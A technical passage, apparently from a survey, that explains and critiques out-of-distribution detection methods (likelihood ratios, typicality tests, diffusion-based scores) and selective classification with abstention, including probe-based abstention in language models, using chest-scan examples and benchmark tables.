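Suppose a model of photographs encodes a plain picture of a house number at 2.0 bits per dimension, and a general-purpose compressor encodes it at 1.5. A detailed in-distribution photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 4.5 under the compressor. Likelihood alone makes the photograph look more OOD. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5 for the house number and 3.5 − 4.5 = −1.0 for the photograph, so the house number now looks more OOD. The compressor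 encodes the house number in fewer bits than the specialised model, which suggests that the model is the wrong one for this image.

The table shows AUROC in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor. The last row uses new CIFAR-10 images, for which the ideal value is 50%.

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
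|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Celebrity faces | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10 test set | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

The correction works for house numbers, but its near-OOD gains are doubtful. Serrà and colleagues compare each test set with the model's training images, and Glow's corrected score separates even new CIFAR-10 images from the training images with an AUROC of 61.8%. Part of its 73.6% AUROC on CIFAR-100 must therefore come from overfitting. PixelCNN++ hardly overfits by this measure, and its AUROC on CIFAR-100 is close to chance. One would expect this if photographs of new classes compress about as well as photographs of old ones, since subtracting the compressed file size then can't separate them.

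Results also depend on the compressor. For a Glow trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, AUROC was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three and PNG the worst. Serrà and colleagues also conclude that larger models detect better, but the gain they cite probably comes from a change of compressor. They report a rise on SVHN from 78.3% to 95.0% between their two largest Glow models with PNG. Elsewhere, they give 95.0% as the value for FLIF and 78.7% as the largest model's value with PNG.

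### Typical likelihoods

The typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues needs no second model. It flags a batch of inputs whose average log-likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, the statistic is

ε = | (1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, they draw 50 batches of size M, with replacement, from held-out ID data, compute ε for each, and take the 99th percentile. This is a bootstrap, which estimates how much a statistic varies by resampling the data.

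Averaging over a batch makes a small shift easier to detect. The Glow model in the previous section encoded CIFAR-10 test photographs at 3.46 bits per dimension on average and house numbers at 2.39. If individual photographs vary with a standard deviation of 0.6, a typical house number is 1.8 standard deviations from the photographs' mean. The average of ten photographs has a standard deviation of 0.19, so the average of ten house numbers is 5.6 standard deviations away.

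The table gives the percentage of batches that the test flagged. All the models are Glow, and the false alarm rate on in-distribution batches was at most 2%.

| Training data | Test data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64 | 100 | 100 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14 | 100 | 100 |
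| Clothing | Pictures of letters | 8 | 69 | 100 |

Larger batches don't help when the ID and OOD likelihoods coincide. A PixelCNN trained on clothing flagged 1% of letter batches at every size in the table, and Glow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR photographs almost the same likelihoods as faces. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even at M = 150. A simple explanation is that pictures from the same source have similar likelihoods whatever they show. Nalisnick and colleagues instead explain the result by calling CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have different classes.

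Most detectors have to judge one input at a time. Serrà and colleagues tested a single-input version, which scores an image by how far its log-likelihood is from the average. With Glow and CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 84.5% on house numbers, a large improvement on plain likelihood, but 57.6% on CIFAR-100 and 45.8% on celebrity faces, where plain likelihood did better. A mixed batch is also a problem, because very plain images and very noisy ones can cancel out in the average. (Tests designed for whole batches compare more than this one average.)

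Morningstar, Ham and colleagues extended the idea in *Density of States Estimation for Out of Distribution Detection*. Their method uses a generative model to compute several statistics of each input, estimates how those statistics are distributed over the ID data, and flags inputs with a rare combination of them. It can catch an input that has an ordinary likelihood but is unusual in another way. Rouzoumka and colleagues quote an average AUROC of 92.8% for this method over nine pairs of datasets. The figures in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for the same nine pairs average only 72.6%. For CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces, the two values are 99.5% and 45.6%, so the result depends heavily on the implementation or the underlying model.

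### Reconstruction with diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from ID images, so it might restore ID inputs more accurately than OOD inputs. *Denoising Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Graham, Pinaya and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method known as DDPM-OOD, which adds several amounts of noise to an input, reconstructs it from each noisy version, and measures how much the reconstructions differ from the original. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) introduces LMD, which hides part of the image and has the model fill it in. A model trained only on faces should replace the hidden part of another object with something face-like. LMD needs about 10,000 evaluations of the network per image.

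Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, show why a diffusion model can reconstruct OOD inputs as well as ID inputs, or better. Let x be a clean image and x_t its noisy version. The denoiser with the smallest squared error for ID data, D_p(x_t), returns the average of all the clean ID images that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability. Let D_q be the corresponding denoiser for the OOD data. For an OOD image, the error of the ID denoiser splits into two parts:

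x − D_p(x_t) = [x − D_q(x_t)] + [D_q(x_t) − D_p(x_t)]

Squaring this and averaging over OOD images gives a cross term, which vanishes because x − D_q(x_t) averages to zero for any given x_t. What remains is

E_q‖x − D_p‖² = E_q‖x − D_q‖² + E_q‖D_q − D_p‖²

The first term on the right is the error that remains even with a denoiser made for the OOD data, so it measures how hard those images are to denoise. The second is the extra error from using the ID denoiser instead. If OOD images have an error of 4 under their own denoiser and the ID denoiser adds 3, their total error is 7. If ID images have an average error of 10, the OOD images look more in-distribution than the ID images do.

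This explanation has the same form as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's account of likelihood, in which low entropy can outweigh a poor fit, except that here the ease of denoising an image can outweigh the mismatch between denoisers. Javid and colleagues measured both terms for models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with SVHN house numbers as the OOD data, using a separate denoiser for the house numbers. The mismatch penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage the house numbers had from being easier to denoise. The two estimated terms summed to within 8.3% of the observed difference in error, so the explanation fits these trained models well. However, these were the two dataset pairs where the squared error was most strongly reversed.

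The result applies to plain squared error. DDPM-OOD still had an AUROC of 94.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which suggests that its way of comparing and combining reconstructions avoids much of the problem. Its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was much lower, at 61.8%.

### How uncertain the denoiser is

EigenScore, the method of Shoushtari and colleagues, measures how varied the clean images are that could have produced a noisy input. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the ideal denoiser's derivative gives the covariance of those images:

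Cov(x | x_t) = σ² ∂D_p(x_t)/∂x_t

A large derivative means that a small change in the noisy image would greatly change the reconstruction. The eigenvalues of the covariance are the variances along its main directions. EigenScore estimates the largest few eigenvalues by repeatedly making small changes to the noisy image and comparing the outputs. It standardises their sum at each noise level using ID data, then adds the results across noise levels.

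Shoushtari and colleagues prove that an ID denoiser has a larger error on OOD images than a denoiser made for those images. They infer that it also has a larger error on OOD images than on ID images, but this doesn't follow, and Javid and colleagues' house numbers are a counterexample. Shoushtari and colleagues' own experiments show that the eigenvalues contain information that the squared error doesn't. With the same noise levels and number of repetitions, EigenScore had an average AUROC of 83.4% over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 65.2% for squared error.

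A one-dimensional example shows when the covariance helps. Suppose every ID value is −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the noise has σ = 2. The ideal denoiser for a noisy reading y is tanh(y/4), and the variance of the possible clean values is 1 − tanh²(y/4). The table compares three clean values. For each, it uses the noisy reading equal to the clean value, which is the centre of the possible readings for that value.

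| Clean value | Denoised value | Squared error | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ID) | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 0 (OOD) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 (OOD) | 0.64 | 5.59 | 0.60 |

The value 0 lies between the two ID values, so the denoiser reconstructs it perfectly. Because it could have come from either ID value, the variance ranks it correctly, though only by a small margin. Javid and colleagues prove a general version of this for ID data on two parallel sheets and OOD data halfway between them. The reverse happens for the value 3, which lies outside the ID range and has a large error but a low variance. Like a softmax output, the variance reflects uncertainty about which ID value is right, and that uncertainty is low for an input far beyond one of them.

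Something similar may explain EigenScore's weakest result. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and celebrity faces as the OOD data, its AUROC was 70.0% in the main comparison but 44.8% at the fixed settings. Using more noise levels improved detection of the faces but worsened detection of house numbers.

### Symmetry and internal sensitivity

GEPC tests whether a diffusion model treats an image and its transformed copy consistently. At each noise level, the model estimates the direction in which the log-density of noisy images rises fastest, s(x_t). GEPC flips, rotates or slightly shifts the noisy image, computes this direction again, and undoes the transformation. If P is the transformation, the discrepancy is

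R(x_t) = ‖P⁻¹ s(P x_t) − s(x_t)‖²

For ID data that are equally probable in either orientation, an ideal model has R = 0. Training enforces this only on ID data, so the discrepancy may grow elsewhere. GEPC averages the discrepancy over seven transformations (one of which leaves the image unchanged) and a few noise levels, and divides by the squared length of s.

Rouzoumka and colleagues motivate this with a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² in every direction, for which s(x) = −(x − μ)/σ². If P changes the sign of x, then P⁻¹s(Px) − s(x) = −2μ/σ², so the discrepancy is zero only when the distribution is centred on zero. A nonzero discrepancy shows that the model is asymmetric, but because the value is the same for every x, a detector that used this fixed model could not tell from it which inputs are OOD.

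Rouzoumka and colleagues used a single model trained on celebrity faces for every ID dataset, and used ID examples for calibration. GEPC's AUROC averaged 90.8% over nine pairs, including 100% with faces as the ID data but 55.4% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. They also applied a model trained on ordinary photographs to radar images of the sea, without retraining it. The discrepancies were low over open water and high at ships and their wakes. They acknowledge that GEPC may perform worse on strongly oriented data. Chest scans are an example, since the heart normally lies on the left and a mirrored scan is itself unusual.

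DUO combines reconstruction error with a measure of sensitivity inside the network. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how the activations of one intermediate layer change. The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the covariance of those changes, averaged over three noise levels. After standardising both scores on ID data, DUO computes

S(x) = γ z_R(x) + (1 − γ) z_J(x)

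where z_R is the reconstruction score, z_J is the sensitivity score, and γ is a weight set from ID data alone. Javid and colleagues use an intermediate layer because later layers can cancel informative responses. For house numbers, sensitivity at the network's output was close to its ID average or below it, while some intermediate layers still responded more strongly than usual.

The table shows AUROC in percent from Javid and colleagues' comparison. Each pair lists the ID dataset first. The mean covers all 12 pairs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and celebrity faces. The last two columns show the computing resources used per image on one A100 GPU.

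| Method | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | Mean of 12 | Network evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 61.8 | 46.2 | 94.4 | 81.7 | 350 | 3.62 |
| LMD | 60.1 | 56.9 | 82.1 | 77.1 | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| GEPC | 58.2 | 42.7 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 16 | 0.15 |
| EigenScore | 88.0 | 64.2 | 81.0 | 83.8 | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 87.6 | 65.7 | 98.6 | 89.7 | 197 | 0.28 |

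DUO scores about 6 points higher than EigenScore on average, but only about 3 points higher than the 86.9% that Shoushtari and colleagues report for their own method. About two-thirds of the 6-point difference comes from the three pairs with SVHN as the OOD data. The methods perform almost equally on the two near-OOD pairs in the table, where DUO's main advantage is that it runs more than 30 times faster. DUO averaged 99.9% on larger images, with human faces as the ID data and animal faces and microscope images as the OOD data.

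EigenScore and DUO are the first methods in this section to do well on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, and they use no labels. The test sets differ, but their AUROC is about the same as the 88.0% that Zhang and colleagues measured on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 with MSP, which needs only one pass through a classifier. When the ID data is CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, both methods drop to about 65%. A hospital with plenty of unlabelled scans might still prefer them, but if it already has a classifier, these results give little reason to replace that classifier's score.

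### Likelihood on learned features

Another way to stop simple pixels from dominating the likelihood is to fit the density to features that a pretrained encoder computes from each image, as Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) do in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*. They argue that likelihood itself is sound and that the image space makes it fail. This agrees with Le Lan and Dinh's point that a density depends on the coordinates, but an encoder does more than change coordinates because it also discards information.

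When a density model is fit to an encoder's features, it is hard to say how much of a good result is due to the likelihood. No density model can separate a new lung disease from pneumonia if the encoder maps both to the same features, but even a crude one will succeed if the encoder puts them far apart. For example, the Mahalanobis score could hardly separate dogs from cats when their features overlapped, while CLIP's features worked well on CIFAR-10 without any density model.

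A fair test would therefore keep the encoder fixed and compare a flexible density model with a single Gaussian or a nearest-neighbour distance. It would also check whether the encoder's own training data included the benchmark's OOD classes, as CLIP's may have.

### Alternatives that nobody names

Likelihood ratios state their assumption about OOD inputs openly. Ren and colleagues assume that OOD inputs resemble ID inputs with scrambled pixels, and Serrà and colleagues assume that an image is more probable if it compresses to a smaller file. The other scores also depend on an alternative distribution, but their formulas don't include one. A score s(x) ranks inputs in the best possible order when the density ratio q(x)/p(x) rises with it, which means that

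q(x) = p(x) h(s(x))

for some increasing function h. Choosing a score therefore amounts to assuming that the OOD density has roughly this form.

The typicality test assumes that OOD inputs become more common relative to ID inputs as the likelihood moves away from its average, equally in both directions. Density of states estimation assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the possible values of several statistics. Fitting a density to features assumes that they are spread evenly over feature space, so changing the encoder changes the assumed OOD distribution. Reconstruction error assumes that OOD images are harder to restore than ID images, which is false for house numbers. EigenScore assumes that OOD images leave the denoiser uncertain between several ID images, and GEPC assumes that they break the symmetries of the ID data.

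DUO comes closest to using explicit outliers. Javid and colleagues describe it as using only ID data, but it chooses its intermediate layer by testing which one best separates ID images from rotated and flipped copies. The copies stand in for OOD inputs, as auxiliary outliers do, although the network never trains on them. For the hospital, they would be upside-down chest scans, and the layer that best separates those from upright scans might not separate scans that show a new disease.

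## Declining to predict

When a scan gets a high OOD score, someone still has to decide whether to use the classifier's answer or send the scan to a radiologist. A selective classifier makes this choice for every input by pairing a classifier with a rule for abstaining. The right rule depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are, and it sometimes requires abstaining on ID inputs.

### Chow's rule

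Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and abstaining costs c. Let m(x) again be the probability of the most likely label. Answering with that label has an expected cost of 1 − m(x), while abstaining costs c whatever the input. Answering is therefore the better choice when

1 − m(x) ≤ c, or equivalently m(x) ≥ 1 − c

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. If a wrong diagnosis costs ten times as much as a radiologist's review, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 90%. If the classifier answers when a scan is 85% likely to show pneumonia, the expected cost is 0.15, which is more than the 0.1 for a review, so the scan should go to the radiologist. With three labels, m(x) can't fall below one third, so a review is never worthwhile if it costs more than two-thirds as much as an error.

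Some errors do more harm than others. Suppose a scan is 96% likely to be clear and 4% likely to show cancer, and missing a cancer has a loss of 5. Answering "clear" then has an expected loss of 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, so the hospital should abstain if abstaining has a lower expected loss, even though the top probability is above 90%.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that fit several labels, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. Chow's rule covers only ambiguity, because m(x) is calculated on the assumption that one of the known labels is right.

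### Coverage and selective risk

A hospital may not know what a review costs relative to an error, but it usually knows how many reviews it can afford. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied abstention as a trade-off between coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, and selective risk, its error rate on those inputs. If h(x) is the predicted label, κ(x) a confidence score such as MSP, and τ the threshold for answering, then

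coverage = P(κ(x) ≥ τ)
selective risk = P(h(x) ≠ y | κ(x) ≥ τ)

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every τ. Suppose a classifier labels ten scans, and its only errors are on the scans ranked sixth and ninth by confidence. If it answers all ten, the selective risk is 20%. At 80% coverage it makes one error in eight answers, a risk of 12.5%. At 60% coverage it makes one error in six, a risk of 17%, and at 50% coverage it makes none. Lower coverage therefore doesn't always mean lower risk.

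### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a procedure for choosing τ so that the selective risk stays below a chosen limit with probability at least 1 − δ. It uses n held-out labelled inputs and tries about log₂ n thresholds in a binary search. At each threshold, it counts the accepted inputs, N, and the errors among them, k, and solves the following equation for b:

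Σ_{j=0}^{k} (N choose j) b^j (1 − b)^{N−j} = δ / ⌈log₂ n⌉

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were above b, k or fewer errors would be very unlikely, so b is an upper bound on the risk. With δ divided by the number of thresholds, the chance that any bound fails stays below δ. The search raises τ when b is over the limit and lowers τ otherwise.

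With 1,000 held-out scans, the search takes ten steps. If δ is 5% and the classifier makes 3 errors on 600 accepted scans, the observed risk is 0.5% and the guaranteed limit is about 1.8%.

The guarantee assumes that deployed inputs follow the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose 5% of incoming scans now show a new disease, and the classifier is confident on half of those. Out of 1,000 scans, it accepts about 570 ordinary ones, with 3 errors, and 25 that show the new disease, all of which it gets wrong. The selective risk is then 28/595, or 4.7%. *Selective classification under distribution shifts* (2024) points out that most earlier work on selective classification makes the same assumption. Guarantees under arbitrary shift require other procedures, which also use unlabelled test inputs.

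Conformal prediction offers another guarantee for ID inputs. A conformal predictor tests each possible label by comparing the labelled input with earlier examples, and outputs the set of labels that don't look too unusual. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally probable, the set misses the correct label at a chosen rate ε. For a classifier with two labels, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues accept only sets with one label. They treat a set with both labels as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection.

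A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the error rate on accepted inputs is

P(error | one label) = [ε − P(empty)] / P(one label)

If 1% of sets are empty, 64% contain one label and ε is 5%, the accepted answers are wrong 6.25% of the time, which is more than ε. Empty sets are also an unreliable way to detect novel inputs. If the comparison uses softmax probabilities, an airplane that the classifier confidently labels a cat produces the set "cat" and passes as an ordinary input.

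### Learning when to decline

Chow's rule is optimal when the classifier's probabilities are correct. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) reviews an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the best one possible. For example, a simple network may give wrong answers with high confidence on one kind of scan. A threshold high enough to reject those scans would also reject correct answers given with less confidence, but a separately learned rule could reject the scans and keep the correct answers.

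SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, learns such a rule together with the classifier. Its network has a prediction head and a selection head that share their earlier layers. The selection head outputs a number γ(x) between 0 and 1, which indicates how strongly the network accepts the input. If ℓ_i is the prediction loss on training input i, φ is the average of γ over the training inputs, and φ* is the target coverage, the loss is

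[(1/n) Σ_i γ(x_i) ℓ_i] / φ + λ max(0, φ* − φ)²

The first part is the average loss on accepted inputs, and the second penalises coverage below the target. Suppose two scans have losses of 0.1 and 2.0. Accepting both gives an average of 1.05. Rejecting the harder one lowers the average to 0.1 but reduces coverage to 50%. With a target of 80% and λ = 32, this adds a penalty of 2.88, for a total of 2.98, which is worse than accepting both. Setting γ to 0.6 for the harder scan brings coverage to 80%, so there is no penalty and the total is 0.81.

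If the network trained only on this loss, it might learn little from inputs that it rejects early in training. SelectiveNet therefore adds an auxiliary head that predicts the label of every training input, so the shared layers learn from all of them. After training, the operator sets a threshold on γ(x) to obtain the desired coverage. Both steps use only ID data, so the selection head is never trained to reject a new disease.

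### Combining errors and OOD inputs

Rejecting likely errors and rejecting OOD inputs can require opposite decisions. If the classifier correctly labels a pneumonia scan from the new scanner, the hospital wants the answer despite the covariate shift. If an ordinary scan has a shadow that could be pneumonia or cancer, the hospital wants a radiologist to look at it, although the scan is ID.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best rule for handling both. With the ID density p(x), the OOD density q(x) and the OOD share π as before, let a be the cost of answering an OOD input, and suppose for now that only abstentions on ID inputs cost anything. The two choices at x then have these expected costs:

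answering: (1 − π) p(x) [1 − m(x)] + π q(x) a
abstaining: (1 − π) p(x) c

The system should abstain when answering costs more. Dividing both by (1 − π) p(x) gives the condition for abstaining:

[1 − m(x)] + c_out q(x)/p(x) > c, where c_out = a π/(1 − π)

If reviewing an OOD input also has cost c, a − c replaces a. Narasimhan and colleagues instead start by limiting the share of inputs the system may reject. Their formula weights the error term by an amount that depends on the other costs, and dividing by that weight gives the same form. This form reduces to Chow's rule when c_out = 0. If errors on ID inputs have zero cost, only the density ratio remains.

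The table applies the rule with c = 0.1 and c_out = 0.01, which corresponds to about 1% of inputs being OOD and errors being equally bad on in-distribution and OOD inputs.

| Scan | m(x) | q(x)/p(x) | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pneumonia | 98% | 0.1 | 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021 | Answer |
| Pneumonia, new scanner | 96% | 1 | 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05 | Answer |
| Ambiguous shadow | 70% | 0.5 | 0.30 + 0.005 = 0.305 | Abstain |
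| Resembles a new disease | 98% | 20 | 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 | Abstain |
| Slightly doubtful on both counts | 94% | 6 | 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12 | Abstain |

The classifier is as confident about the scan that resembles a new disease as about the typical pneumonia, but the density ratio raises the estimated risk of answering too high. The system would accept the last scan if it used either term alone. The new-scanner row assumes that p(x) covers every scan for which some known label is right. If p(x) described only scans from the old scanner, it would be tiny for a scan from the new scanner, and the ratio could cause the system to reject a scan it should classify.

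When an error on any input has a loss of 1 and every review has a loss of c, the rule simplifies to answering if P(ID | x) m(x) ≥ 1 − c. This is Chow's rule applied to the probability that the answer is right, allowing for OOD inputs. A classifier trained with an outlier class estimates the same product, with auxiliary outliers in place of real OOD inputs.

MSP can't provide this probability. Suppose a scan from the hospital's current patients has a 90% probability of showing the new disease, 9% of showing pneumonia, and 0.5% each of being clear or showing cancer. A classifier that knows only the last three labels divides their probabilities by their total of 10%, so it assigns 90% to pneumonia. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that no fixed MSP threshold works for every such problem. They note that the best rule rejects when the MSP is above some threshold, the opposite of the usual practice.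 But that threshold varies with the input, so a high MSP is a sign of an unknown class only if the division inflated it enough.

### Estimating the combined rule

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two plug-in estimators, which replace the unknown quantities in the rule with estimates. The black-box version needs only ID data and combines any score for likely errors, such as MSP, with any OOD score, such as one based on the size of the network's gradients. However, the rule adds an error probability to a scaled density ratio, and most OOD scores are not density ratios. An OOD score that ranks inputs well but has the wrong scale can lead to poor decisions when combined with MSP.

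The loss-based version learns both quantities from labelled ID data and, like WOODS, an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD inputs. Its losses are designed so that the estimates approach the right values given enough data. Rare OOD inputs are a problem for it, as they are for WOODS. If 1% of the mixture is OOD, the density of the scan that resembles a new disease is only 1.19 times as high in the mixture as among ID inputs. For an ordinary scan, the ratio is about 1. Narasimhan and colleagues report results competitive with existing methods on image benchmarks, for both selective classification and OOD detection.

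### The gap to ideal selection

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares selective classifiers with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. If A is the accuracy on all inputs, the ideal selective accuracy is 100% up to a coverage of A, and A divided by coverage beyond that. In the example of ten scans, A is 80%, so the ideal accuracy at 80% coverage is 100%. The classifier's actual accuracy at that coverage is 87.5%, which is 12.5 points lower.

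They prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise, from inputs so ambiguous that even the best classifier sometimes gets them wrong.
- Approximation error, from a network too limited to match the best classifier.
- Ranking error, from accepting inputs on which the network is less likely to be right than on some that it rejects.
- Statistical noise, from estimating the threshold and accuracy on a finite sample.
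- A remainder that covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

Bayes noise alone can produce a large gap. If a classifier has an 80% chance of being right on every scan, no ordering of the scans can raise its selective accuracy above 80%. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that the terms interact. For example, a larger network may reduce both approximation and ranking error, so a measured gap is hard to attribute to separate causes.

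Calibration adjusts confidence scores so that about 90% of answers given 90% confidence are right. A calibration method that only stretches or squeezes the scores leaves their order unchanged, so at any given coverage the system accepts the same inputs and makes the same errors.

Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides the logits by a constant T and can slightly change the order of inputs by confidence. An input with logits 2, 0 and 0 has an MSP of 79%, while one with logits 1.2, 0 and −9 has 77%. With T = 2, these become 58% and 64%, so the second input ranks higher. Such changes add no new information about which answers are wrong, and Rabanser and Papernot found that they barely affected the gap.

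Calibration is still useful for Chow's rule, which compares a probability with a penalty. If a classifier gives 95% confidence to answers that are right 85% of the time, a threshold of 90% accepts answers that it should reject. Calibration can correct this overconfidence.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives results for CIFAR-100. In the table, the gap is the area between the ideal and actual curves over all coverage levels, and the calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. Lower is better for both. Self-adaptive training gradually replaces doubtful training labels with the network's own predictions, and the ensemble averages five networks.

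| Method | Small network, gap | Small network, calibration error | ResNet-18, gap | ResNet-18, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all the calibration error but barely reduced the gap. The ensemble reduced the gap by about a quarter, and switching to ResNet-18 reduced it by more than half.

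Rabanser and Papernot also tested a classifier on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for cancer detection whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. The gap was 0.081 on in-distribution images and wider on images from the new hospital. Corrupting CIFAR-10 photographs also widened the gap, from 0.004 on clean images to 0.106 at the highest severity. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that selective classifiers become confidently wrong under shift, so operators should also use methods that detect the shift or make the ranking more robust.

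The increase may exaggerate how much the ranking deteriorated. A classifier that accepted inputs in random order would have a gap of −A log A, where A is its accuracy. That gap is 0.05 at 95% accuracy and 0.25 at 70%, so a drop in accuracy can widen the gap even if confidence remains just as informative about errors. Either way, the hospital has the same practical problem, because a threshold chosen at one site may allow many more errors at another.

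### Language models that decline to answer

Rabanser and Papernot ran the same analysis on two sizes of Gemma 3, Google's language model. They used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (many academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The confidence score was the MSP of the answer's first token. The last column of the table gives −A log A, the gap that random ordering would produce at the same accuracy.

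| Model and test | Accuracy | Gap | Gap with random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 |
| 12 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 |
| 4 billion parameters, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 |
| 12 billion parameters, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 |

The larger model has a smaller gap on both tests, which Rabanser and Papernot attribute to its greater capacity. But in every row the gap is between 35% and 37% of its value under random ordering. The larger model seems to make fewer errors, but its confidence seems no better at identifying them. For the smaller model, the gap was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions with the clearest answers and 0.316 on the quarter with the most disputed ones. Random ordering never produces a gap above 0.37, so confidence was of little use on the disputed questions.

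A language model that reasons step by step can also abstain partway through an answer. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) assigns a reward of 1 to a correct final answer, 0 to a wrong one, and ρ, between 0 and 1, to abstaining. After each token, the method estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct and abstains if that probability is below ρ. This is Chow's rule with ρ = 1 − c, applied repeatedly.

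The estimate comes from a probe, a small two-layer network that reads the language model's internal activations. To train it, Davidov and colleagues generated complete solutions and labelled every position in each one by whether the final answer was right. They compared the method with using the same kind of probe only once, either before the solution began or at a fixed point within it. They also tried asking the model whether it could answer correctly, and fine-tuning it to predict when to abstain.

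The table gives selective accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, when each method abstains on 90% of them.

| Model | Accuracy without abstention | Best method before generation | Best method at a fixed point | Checking after every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

On GSM8K, an easier set of school problems, both models' accuracy rose from 87–88% to 92% when they abstained on 10% of problems. A probe trained on one set of problems also beat the other methods when tested on the other set. Checking after every token saves less computation than abstaining before generation, since the model has already written part of the solution by the time it abstains. At 10% abstention, checking after every token saved 63–86% as many tokens as probing before generation.

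A model with high selective accuracy may still abstain on many problems it would have solved. Out of 100 OlympiadBench problems, Phi-3-mini would normally solve 16. When it answers only 10 of them at 64% accuracy, it solves about 6, so it loses about 10 correct answers and avoids about 80 wrong ones. Under Davidov and colleagues' rewards, this increases the total reward if each abstention earns more than about 0.11 times the reward for a correct answer.

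The stopping rule can also stop too early, because it compares stopping now with finishing the solution and ignores the option of stopping later. Suppose ρ is 0.55 and the probability of success is 0.5, but the next step will reveal whether the solution works. The rule stops, which gives 0.55. Waiting one step would give 1 with probability 0.5 and 0.55 otherwise, an average of 0.775, not counting the extra computation. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge the value of waiting, and prove that their rule is the best possible only when the underlying model already generates the best possible solutions.

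Every question in these tests had a right answer. A question with a false premise has no correct direct answer, which makes it more like a scan of the hospital's new disease. A probe trained only on solvable problems may be as confident about such a question as the chest-scan classifier is about the new disease.

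## Testing a batch of inputs for dataset shift

Every detector described so far, except the typicality test, judges one input at a time, so it can't detect label shift, where only the class proportions change. A dataset-shift test compares a reference sample from the training distribution with a batch of recent inputs to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. It needs no labels for the recent inputs.

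### Null hypotheses and permutations

Let p again be the distribution of ID inputs and w the distribution of recent inputs. The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that w = p. The test computes a statistic that tends to be larger when the samples differ more, and then a p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a significance level α, usually 5%, the test rejects the null hypothesis.

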